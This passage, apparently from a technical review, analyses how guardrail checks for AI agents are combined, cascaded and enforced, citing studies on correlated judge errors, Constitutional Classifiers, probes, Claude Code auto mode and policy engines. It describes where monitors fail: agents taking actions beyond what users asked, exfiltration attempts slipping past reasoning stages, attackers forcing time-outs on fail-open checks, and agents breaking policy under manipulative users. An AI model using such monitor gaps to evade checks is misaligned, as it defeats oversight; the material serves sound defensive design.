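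The "most restrictive" rule is more flexible than "any flag blocks" because it also allows masking or human review. But it requires ranking the interventions, and the order isn't always obvious. Sending Jane Doe's details to a human reviewer delays the reply without removing them, while masking removes them without anyone asking why the agent had them. A policy could require both masking and review.

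Every rule also needs a way to handle a missing result. If the personal-data detector times out, an "any flag blocks" rule releases the reply because no flag arrived. A weighted score that leaves out the missing check treats the reply as if it had passed. It is safer to treat a missing result from an important check as a failure and hold the reply.

### The weighted score

Two engineers at eBay use a weighted score in a system that drafts summaries for payment disputes. In Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense*, each check j gives a draft y a result g_j(y) between 0 and 1, where 1 means the draft satisfies the check. Each check also has a weight w_j. The compliance score is the weighted average:

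C(y) = sum(w_j g_j(y)) / sum(w_j)

Suppose the bank gives its four checks equal weight. The reply about Jane Doe passes three and fails the personal-data check, so it scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank sends the reply and leaks personal data.

The bank could give the personal-data check more weight. A complete failure on one check guarantees a score below a threshold t only if that check holds more than 1 − t of the total weight. At a threshold of 0.7, a check needs more than 30% of the weight to have this veto, so at most three checks can have it. Adding checks can also remove a veto by accident. Suppose the personal-data check has a weight of 1.5 and the other three have 1 each. The leaking reply scores 3 / 4.5, or 0.67, and the bank blocks it. If a colleague later adds two minor formatting checks with a weight of 1 each and the reply passes both, it scores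 5 / 6.5, or 0.77, and the bank sends it.

There are still good reasons to use a score. Agaram Sundar and Morabia argue that it puts very different rules on one scale, so one threshold can serve many uses and a team can adjust the weights without changing the code. A score also allows for small faults, such as a summary that runs slightly over its length limit but may still be worth sending. It can also rank two imperfect drafts, which a yes-or-no rule cannot do.

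eBay's system depends on that last ability. It writes several drafts in parallel, scores them all and stops once one reaches the threshold. If time runs out first, the published pseudocode returns the best draft so far, even one below the threshold, although an accompanying diagram sends such cases to human review. The system also redacts personal data from the evidence before it drafts anything, which makes a leak less likely than the formula alone suggests. But a moderation violation in the evidence only lowers the score.

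Choosing among several drafts also gives an unreliable check more chances to make a mistake. Suppose all five drafts leak personal data and the check misses 10% of leaks, independently each time. The chance that at least one draft passes the check is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. That draft then has the best score on personal data, so the system is likely to pick it.

eBay's results do not settle whether the scoring rule is sound. A typical run reaches 91% compliance, but that score could mean several slight faults or the complete failure of a check with 9% of the weight. Sellers won 45.7% of disputes that used the system's summaries and 34.6% of those in a comparison group, but eBay did not assign the cases at random or try another combination rule.

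### Hard gates

*ADMITBench* takes the opposite approach to serious failures. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, evaluate the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It is a method for offline tests and does not run as a guardrail, but a decision layer could use the same rule. Each piece of advice has to pass five gates:

- The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
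- The evidence is sound and up to date.
- The advice deals with the relevant hazard.
- The adviser has the authority to propose the action, and procedure allows it.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

ADMITBench gives no overall score to advice that fails any gate. Advice that passes all of them gets a weighted score, which ranks it against other acceptable advice. For example, a model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that it has no authority to order. This advice would get no overall score, whereas a weighted average would let the correct diagnosis make up for some of the overreach.

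The software records the missing score as "None" rather than zero. A zero would put dangerous advice on the same scale as unhelpful advice, and an average could then hide it. For example, nine answers at 0.9 and one at zero average 0.81, which still looks acceptable. But "None" can hide a failure too, because an average that skips it is 0.9. Misra and colleagues therefore call for reports that count the failures at each gate and list every check that a piece of advice failed.

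Gates could also push a system towards doing nothing, or towards acting when it should wait. ADMITBench reduces the second risk by treating "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions that can pass every gate. Similarly, the bank's agent could refer the double charge to a colleague when the ledger is unavailable.

The main objection to gates is that they depend entirely on the accuracy of their checks. A personal-data detector that mistakes order numbers for account numbers would keep blocking harmless replies, and no other evidence could overrule it. ADMITBench avoids part of this problem because its gates apply declared rules to structured records, while a guardrail often has to judge free text. Misra and colleagues also report no comparison of models under their rule, and their two example plants come from the same project.

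For most deployments, it is sensible to combine gates with a weighted score, as ADMITBench does. The bank should use gates for failures that the rest of a reply can't make up for, such as disclosing another customer's data or offering a refund above the limit. It can put tone, length and format into the weighted score. If a gate's detector is noisy, failing the gate can lead to masking or review instead of a block.

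### How errors add up

Adding checks usually catches more violations, but it also produces more false alarms. If any flag blocks, a permissible message gets through only when every check passes it. With five independent checks that each have a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is

1 − 0.99^5 = 0.049, or about 4.9%.

If five independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of permissible messages, and any flag blocks the message, together they wrongly block about 49,000 of every million permissible messages, compared with 10,000 for a single check. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each of the five would need a rate of about 0.2%. When each check's rate is 1%, the combined rate is lower if the checks tend to flag the same permissible messages, and it falls to 1% if they always do.

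Adding checks can reduce misses, because a violation gets through only if every check that could catch it misses it. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, if their errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same violations, they still miss 10% together. This calculation applies only to checks for the same problem, so the bank's tone detector does not reduce the number of account numbers that get out.

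Most real pairs fall somewhere between the two extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks with miss rates p1 and p2:

P(both miss) = p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 when they are independent. For two checks that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, the combined miss rate is 4.6%, compared with 1% for independent checks. Adding the second check still cuts misses by more than half.

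### Which checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such correlations on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The checks were a layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The table below shows two of Yang's pairs and the LlamaFirewall pair. The LlamaFirewall figures come from its attack rates above and count the attacks that would have succeeded without protection.

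| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck | 43% and 16% | 7.0% | 9.9% |

The patterns had a higher miss rate than the second judge, but combining them with the first judge worked better because the two missed different actions. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. The misses of a DeepSeek judge overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as misses overlapped among judges from a single company.

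A check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the existing checks. Yang, for example, added patterns for cloud services, which cut the pattern layer's misses by 20%. But when combined with any three of the judges, the new patterns caught nothing extra, because at least one of the three already caught each of those actions. A developer choosing between two detectors should therefore count the violations each one catches that the existing checks miss.

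These results have limits. Yang also wrote the pattern layer, and the three collections of actions come from the same project. On a collection from another team, where every check missed most of the dangerous actions, the errors of a pattern layer and a judge were only about halfway between fully overlapping and independent. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and Yang's formal test could not establish that the patterns and judges were independent. Independent errors are not enough if a check is weak. The original patterns missed 53% of dangerous actions involving cloud services and databases, so even with independent errors they would let through about half of what a judge missed.

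The count of misses also depends on what happens after a check asks for human review. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. A bank with nobody available to review refunds should use the higher figure, unless its software holds each refund until someone answers.

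Checks can also have the same language gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against estimating the risk in India by multiplying miss rates measured in English, because if an input filter cannot process Telugu written in Latin letters, the output filter may well fail on it too.

### Why more votes may not help

Voting reduces errors only to the extent that the checks make different ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a guard against prompt injection that raises an alarm when enough of its layers vote for one, and gives an upper limit on its false alarm rate. If each layer has a false positive rate of 10% and half of them must agree, the limit is about 4% with ten layers and under 0.01% with thirty. But the limit comes from a standard formula that assumes independent votes. Layers that examine the same text are unlikely to be independent, so the real rate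 could be much higher.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of N votes, each correct with probability p, when every pair has correlation ρ:

Variance = (p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When the votes are independent, the second factor is 1 and the variance keeps shrinking as N grows. At a correlation of 0.4, fifteen votes give the same variance as 2.3 independent votes, and adding more votes can't raise that equivalent above 2.5.

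A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Guardrail decisions differ from multiple-choice law questions, so the gap may be larger or smaller for them.

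Correcting for shared errors is harder than detecting them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared a plain majority vote with rules that account for the dependence between language-model judges, and none of these rules was consistently better than the majority vote. A method that learned from earlier data which rule to use improved precision, the share of flags that are correct, by only 0.24 percentage points over the majority vote in one set of tests. Replacing one of several similar judges with a different kind of check is likely to help more than changing how their votes are combined.

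Accurate figures for each check may not predict how the whole system behaves, because one check can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards, including one that added instructions to the prompt and one that altered its characters. Measurements of the separate safeguards implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

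## Ordering checks by cost and delay

Running every check on every message is expensive when one of the checks is a large language model. A cascade runs a cheap check on every message and sends only the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. For example, the bank could score each message with a small classifier and send only those with suspicious scores to a guard model that reasons through the policy.

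### What a cascade costs

If the cheap check costs c1 per message, the dearer one costs c2, and a share p of messages goes on to the dearer one, the expected cost per message is

c1 + p c2

If the first check costs 1 unit per message, the second costs 100, and 2% of messages are escalated to the second, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per message. Sending every message straight to the more expensive check would cost 100 units per message.

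The saving depends heavily on p. If the bank launches a new product and the classifier finds 10% of messages doubtful, the cost rises from 3 units to 11. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade that saves money at first can become a net loss in this way, so developers should continue to monitor how many cases the first stage settles.

The same paper shows why it is hard to judge one stage alone. In its example, three models cost 1, 2 and 100 units per request. Including the cheapest model lowers the expected cost from 22 units to 12.8, although it settles only 10% of requests and saves an average of just 0.2 units on the middle model. The larger saving comes from the most expensive model, because the middle model's checker would wrongly reject those same requests and pass them on to it.

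Sometimes no threshold makes a cascade worthwhile. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) analyses cascades that answer questions, but the reasoning also applies to guardrails. A cascade is cheaper than using the more expensive check alone only if p, the share of items escalated, is below 1 − c1/c2. If the cheap check costs half as much as the expensive one, p must stay below 50%. A cheap check whose confidence is no better than chance would then escalate fewer than half of its mistakes, which may be too few to meet the quality target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the fast judge was near chance and the cascade had to escalate at least 92.3% of items to meet its target.

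### Choosing the doubtful cases

Some cascades escalate every input that scores above a single threshold and leave all blocking to the second stage. Others use two thresholds, so the first check passes inputs with low scores, blocks those with high scores and escalates the rest. Two thresholds save more calls to the second stage, but the first check then blocks harmless inputs that it wrongly scores high, and the second stage never reviews them.

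A middle band that is too wide can send much of the traffic to the slow check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side escalates only borderline scores, from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30, which includes most innocent messages because they score near 0.

### The first stage limits recall

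A violation that passes the cheap first check never reaches the more expensive second one. If the first check catches 90% of violations, the cascade can't catch more than 90%, however good the second check is. If the system blocks only what both checks flag, the cascade's recall is the first check's recall multiplied by the share of escalated violations that the second check catches.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for each stage of a working cascade. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode checks its riskier actions before they run. A model instructed to err towards blocking first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning before it answers. Anthropic tested the cascade on 10,000 ordinary actions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and 1,000 synthetic attempts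 to exfiltrate data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the overreaching actions it received. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The 17% figure is rough because it rests on only 52 real cases, but a second stage in this design cannot reduce misses, since it can only remove flags.

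Setting the first threshold low therefore makes sense, because a false alarm at that stage leads to some extra computing and a short delay rather than a refusal.

That reasoning weakens when the last stage is a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so careful engineers might do better. Still, a bank that escalates hundreds of harmless refunds a day to one employee should expect that employee to start approving them by habit.

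### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

The best-documented attempt to reduce the cost of a guardrail is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model generated training examples from the list, and the team used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Unlike a policy-conditioned guard, these classifiers must be retrained on new examples when the rules change.

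An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of test jailbreaks, while the model's own training alone blocked 14%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample, and the same rate would produce 3,800 per million conversations.

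### The redesign of 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps:

1. They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more.
2. They put a model about a third of the size in front of it, which screened everything and escalated about 10% of traffic.
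3. They replaced that smaller model with a linear probe.

The cost formula shows why the third step was needed. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade in step 2 uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that, so the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute; making the large classifier more efficient would have saved little.

A linear probe meets that need because it reuses activations, the numbers that the guarded model's layers already compute as they process each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the same formula that OpenGuardrails applies to the difference between its two logits.

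Suppose a probe used only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. The total is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69. A real probe does the same calculation with far more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

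A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a bank that rents a model through a web service usually can't build one and has to rely on the provider. Each new model also needs its own probe.

Training a probe to score text as it appears is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. If two replies share a harmless opening but only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole reply flagged. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

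### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

The team set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Otherwise, a classifier could appear stronger merely because it refused more. At these thresholds, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of the two external classifiers and almost as many as the larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

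The two kinds of check also complemented each other. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a probe and a classifier make more independent errors than two classifiers do, and a second check can substantially reduce misses only if its errors are independent enough of the first's. A weighted average of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores beat every other pair they tried. They chose each pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

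In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before conversion to probabilities. The probe still limits recall, but it catches more by escalating 5.5% of traffic than it could at a threshold that flags only 0.1%.

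The table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute | Serious breaches found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
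| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is convincing. The reported fortyfold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four, but the saving over the rebuilt 2025 design is still about 29 times. The compute formula also predicts the last step well. With a probe that adds almost no compute, it gives about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

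The other gains are less certain. One breach in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that the final system is harder to break than the cascade before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But in the table, the rebuilt 2025 design has a rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade with the small model has a lower rate than the final system. The 0.05% was measured over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, where the system logged its verdicts without enforcing them.

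### Probes and cascades elsewhere

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that Google DeepMind applied to a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes and used two thresholds to decide which prompts to send to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error rate than Flash alone, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse.

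Their work also shows how badly a probe can fail on unfamiliar input. A simple linear probe, trained only on short prompts, averaged its scores over the whole prompt. It missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where averaging diluted the scores of a few harmful lines. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts. In a cascade, the first probe's failure would be hard to notice, because the language model would never receive the prompts the probe missed.

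A cascade can still save money when its second stage shares the first stage's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied cascades that grade text, in which a fast model called Jev runs before a language model. On most tests the cascade matched the best language model at 10% to 60% of the cost, but on two it saved nothing. The language model would have repeated most of Jev's mistakes, so accepting Jev's confident verdicts reduced accuracy only slightly. Shared mistakes also limit a cascade's gain over the best single judge, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports as at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal thresholds.

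### Average delay and the slowest requests

A cascade also shortens the average wait, but some messages still wait much longer. Suppose the fast check takes 5 milliseconds, the slow one takes 500, and 2% of messages need both. The average wait is 5 + 0.02 × 500 = 15 milliseconds, but 98% of messages wait 5 milliseconds and the rest wait 505. Developers can therefore learn little about the worst waits from an average such as Jev-Guard's 58 milliseconds, and they usually track the slowest 1% of requests as well.

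Running checks in parallel, as OneShield does, costs no more than running them one after another, and five 100-millisecond checks finish in 100 milliseconds instead of 500. This suits checks that every message needs. It makes less sense for the cascade above, where starting both checks at once would save 5 milliseconds on a few messages but raise the cost from 3 units to 101.

An input check can also run while the model begins its reply, if the application holds the text until the check finishes. If the model takes 600 milliseconds to produce its first words and the check takes 500, the check adds no delay for the customer. The bank wastes some computing on replies that it then blocks. It can't issue a refund while the check is still running, because the payment might go through before the check finishes.

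Occasional slow calls affect parallel checks more, and the chance of at least one slow call grows with the number of checks, as it does for false alarms. An agent that takes 20 steps with five checks at each makes 100 calls. If 1% of calls are slow, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the 100 is slow is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Heavy traffic makes slow calls more common because requests queue. In a cascade, a burst of doubtful messages can also overload the slowest check, because they all reach it at once.

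### Checking text while it streams

Chatbots that display text as the model writes it need checks that don't wait for the full reply. One solution is to hold back one or more chunks of the reply and scan them before releasing them. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts language models. AWS says this adds some delay but improves accuracy. A violation can still span two chunks. If one chunk ends with "4071" and the next begins with "8825", a detector that scans them separately may miss Jane Doe's account number, so each scan needs to include some of the earlier text.

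The alternative is to show the text at once and scan it in the background. Microsoft introduced this option for approved customers of its Azure OpenAI service. The text appears smoothly, but Microsoft warns that the filter's signal arrives late and that customers may see harmful passages first. That may be acceptable for mild profanity, but not for an account number, which the bank can't take back once someone has read it.

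Constitutional Classifiers take a third approach, producing a new score at every token and stopping the reply when the score passes the threshold. This allows the quickest reaction, but the classifier then has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in one long answer, so the smoothing matters.

The surrounding software has to stop the output as soon as the classifier raises a flag. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, which made it seem that one person had broken the system completely. A bank that tests only the classifier would not find such a fault.

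### When a check times out

Every application must limit how long it waits for a check, and that limit determines how often it has to act without a verdict. At 30 requests a second, the slowest 1% of Persona Guardrail's calls took more than 100 milliseconds. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, such a system would time out about once every three seconds, so it would routinely use its rule for handling time-outs.

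When a check is down, the application can let messages through (failing open) or stop them (failing closed). The argument for failing open is that nearly all messages are harmless. If 0.04% are violations and the check is down for 10,000 messages, failing open lets through about 4 violations, while failing closed stops about 9,996 permissible messages. Stopping a permissible message can also do more harm than missing a violation, as when a crashed profanity filter prevents a customer from reporting a stolen card.

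Some errors do far more harm than a delay, and attackers can cause time-outs, which are both reasons to fail closed. If very long messages slow down a check that fails open, an attacker can bypass it by sending one. At a violation rate of 0.04%, failing closed is worthwhile if letting a violation through does at least 2,500 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a message. Disclosing a customer's account details might be that harmful, but a rude reply would not be.

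The balance changes when the second stage of a cascade times out, because the first stage has already flagged the message. With auto mode's first-stage error rates and the same 0.04% base rate of violations, about 0.44% of escalated messages are violations. Failing closed is then justified if letting a violation through does only about 230 times as much harm as blocking a harmless message. A system could reasonably fail open when the first stage times out and fail closed when the second does.

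The application also has options between the two. It can retry, use a faster check with a stricter threshold, or hold the action while the conversation continues. During an outage, the bank's agent could still explain how refunds work and tell the customer that the payment will take longer.

Whichever rule applies, the software has to detect that a check failed. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, includes a response from January 2024 with the error "The contents are not filtered". The usual field for filter results was empty, and the call had otherwise finished normally. The reply was blank, so it contained nothing harmful. But an application that checked only for flagged categories would have found none and treated the unfiltered response as safe.

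## Checking an agent's actions with exact rules and with models

An agent's refund call is easier to check than its reply because the call has named fields with exact values, such as a payment number and an amount. Code can compare those values with a rule and reach the same verdict every time, whereas a guard model has to interpret the free text of a reply. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls checks against exact rules symbolic guardrails and checks that rely on a model's judgement neural guardrails.

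### From tool call to verdict

An agent does not run a tool itself. It writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out, which leaves room for a check in between:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as a refund of $20 on a certain payment.
2. The software stops the call at an enforcement point and describes it as data: the agent, the customer it is serving, the tool, the arguments and the target, which here is the payment.
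3. A policy engine, a program that evaluates rules against data, compares this description with the policy.
4. The software runs the call, holds it for approval or refuses it.

For the double charge, the bank's rule might look like this:

```
when the agent calls refund(payment, amount):
    if the payment is not the logged-in customer's:  refuse
    if the ledger shows no duplicate charge:         refuse
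    if the bank has already refunded the payment:    refuse
    if amount <= 0 or amount > the payment:          refuse
    if amount <= $50:                                run
    otherwise:                                       hold for approval
```

The $20 refund goes through if the ledger shows the second charge, while a $200 refund waits for an employee's approval. To write the rule as code, the bank must also settle the conflict between clauses 2 and 3 of its policy. In this version, the ledger must show an error in every case, and the $50 limit only determines whether an employee has to approve the refund.

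The rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The agent supplies the payment number and the amount, but the customer's identity should come from the login and the payment history from the ledger, so that nobody can change them by persuading the agent. One check in Hong and colleagues' experiments is weaker because, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the software compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent itself supplies. An agent that passed the owner's ID while serving someone else would satisfy the check, unless another rule tied the ID to the login.

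A control can check only the actions that reach it, so Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, recommends in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that agents never hold unrestricted credentials. He would let read-only queries run automatically, check reversible changes more closely and require approval for irreversible ones. He says that requiring approval for every action on live systems makes agents nearly useless during incidents.

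### Open Policy Agent, Cedar and AgentSpec

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine for software of all kinds, including servers and network gateways. A program sends it structured data and gets back a decision, which the program has to enforce. The decision can also be structured data, so a rule can return "hold for approval" with a reason.

In its rule language, Rego, a rule that refers to a missing value gives the result "undefined", which is not the same as false. Suppose the bank refuses refunds above $50 and runs everything else. If a call arrives without an amount, the comparison is undefined, so the refusal does not apply and the refund runs. It is safer to refuse by default and list the conditions under which a refund may run, but a missing value can still get through. An example in the documentation refuses by default but allows any network setup in which it finds no violations,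 so a server with no protocols listed would pass.

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing rules about who may do what. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes its two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid". Each applies to a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and can have conditions. *RAISE* (2026) notes that Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit rule applies, so a forgotten permit rule leads to a refusal. Cedar can also catch a misspelled field before a policy goes into use by checking the policy against a schema, which lists the application's entities, attributes and actions.

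AWS released Cedar checks for agents in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and evaluates each request. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes how a call becomes data: the login determines the principal, each tool becomes an action, and the tool's arguments become the context. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* gives an example rule that permits refunds under 200 for users with the role "refund-agent".

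Such a rule could enforce the bank's $50 limit but not its ledger condition, because these policies can use only the call's own arguments as context. The refund tool would have to check the ledger itself. The gateway can also only allow or deny a call, so holding a refund for approval needs additional software. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that the same policy layer has also supported AWS's content checks since June 2026.

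AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the software checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, it asks the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The software evaluates the rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes, which adds only milliseconds.

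The researchers first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent that received risky instructions. Their counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The rate is 91% without two of the 25 risk categories, in which the agent's code did not contain the relevant flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

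AgentSpec's rules stopped a household robot agent from carrying out every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show that AgentSpec can express rules against known risks, but not that those rules would catch dangers nobody had anticipated.

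### Which requirements code can enforce

Code can exactly enforce a requirement that leaves nothing to interpretation if it has the relevant facts before the action runs. Hong and colleagues looked for such requirements in 80 tests of agent safety and security. They found that 61% of the tests gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

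One study used two tests with checkable rules: τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves airline customers, and CAR-bench, which covers an in-car voice assistant. It also used MedAgentBench, a medical-records test that had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. After excluding statements that the agent's behaviour could not satisfy or break, they had 126 requirements. They judged 93 of these (74%) to be enforceable in code: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records.

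They considered six kinds of check:

| Check | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| Validate the call | Cancel a ticket only for its owner |
| Restrict the format | Reject output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Ask the user | Have fixed code request confirmation before a cancellation |
| Use a fixed reply | Show a preset summary after a cancellation |
| Enforce an order | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
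| Restrict information flow | Keep other passengers' details from the agent |

The first four take little work to build and covered 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five requirements, all medical, needed checks on order or information flow.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of questions in a conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a weaker but more precise substitute that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who asks for "some money back".

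They then ran the agents with and without the checks. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times.

| Test and model | Runs with violations, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
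| Medical records, manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test. Without the checks, a medical agent that built its own web requests instead of using purpose-made tools had higher violation rates, 39% with ordinary users and 78% with manipulative ones.

The gains in completed tasks were statistically significant for the car and the medical records, but not for the airline, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because a refused call returned an error message explaining why, so the agent could try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result. This may also explain why AgentSpec's robot completed fewer safe tasks, since at least some of its rules simply stopped the agent.

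The zeros arise because the experiment defined a violation as a call that the checks would refuse. For the medical agent, the checks covered only 23 of the policy's 88 original requirements. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated more of the same policy into Cedar and replayed the recorded runs. Their rules blocked 56% of the runs that Hong and colleagues had counted as free of violations.

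That figure probably overstates the problem. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a rule that refused every change would have blocked all 86. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under their rules, but they warn that overly strict policies lead developers to switch the protection off.

### Turning a written policy into code

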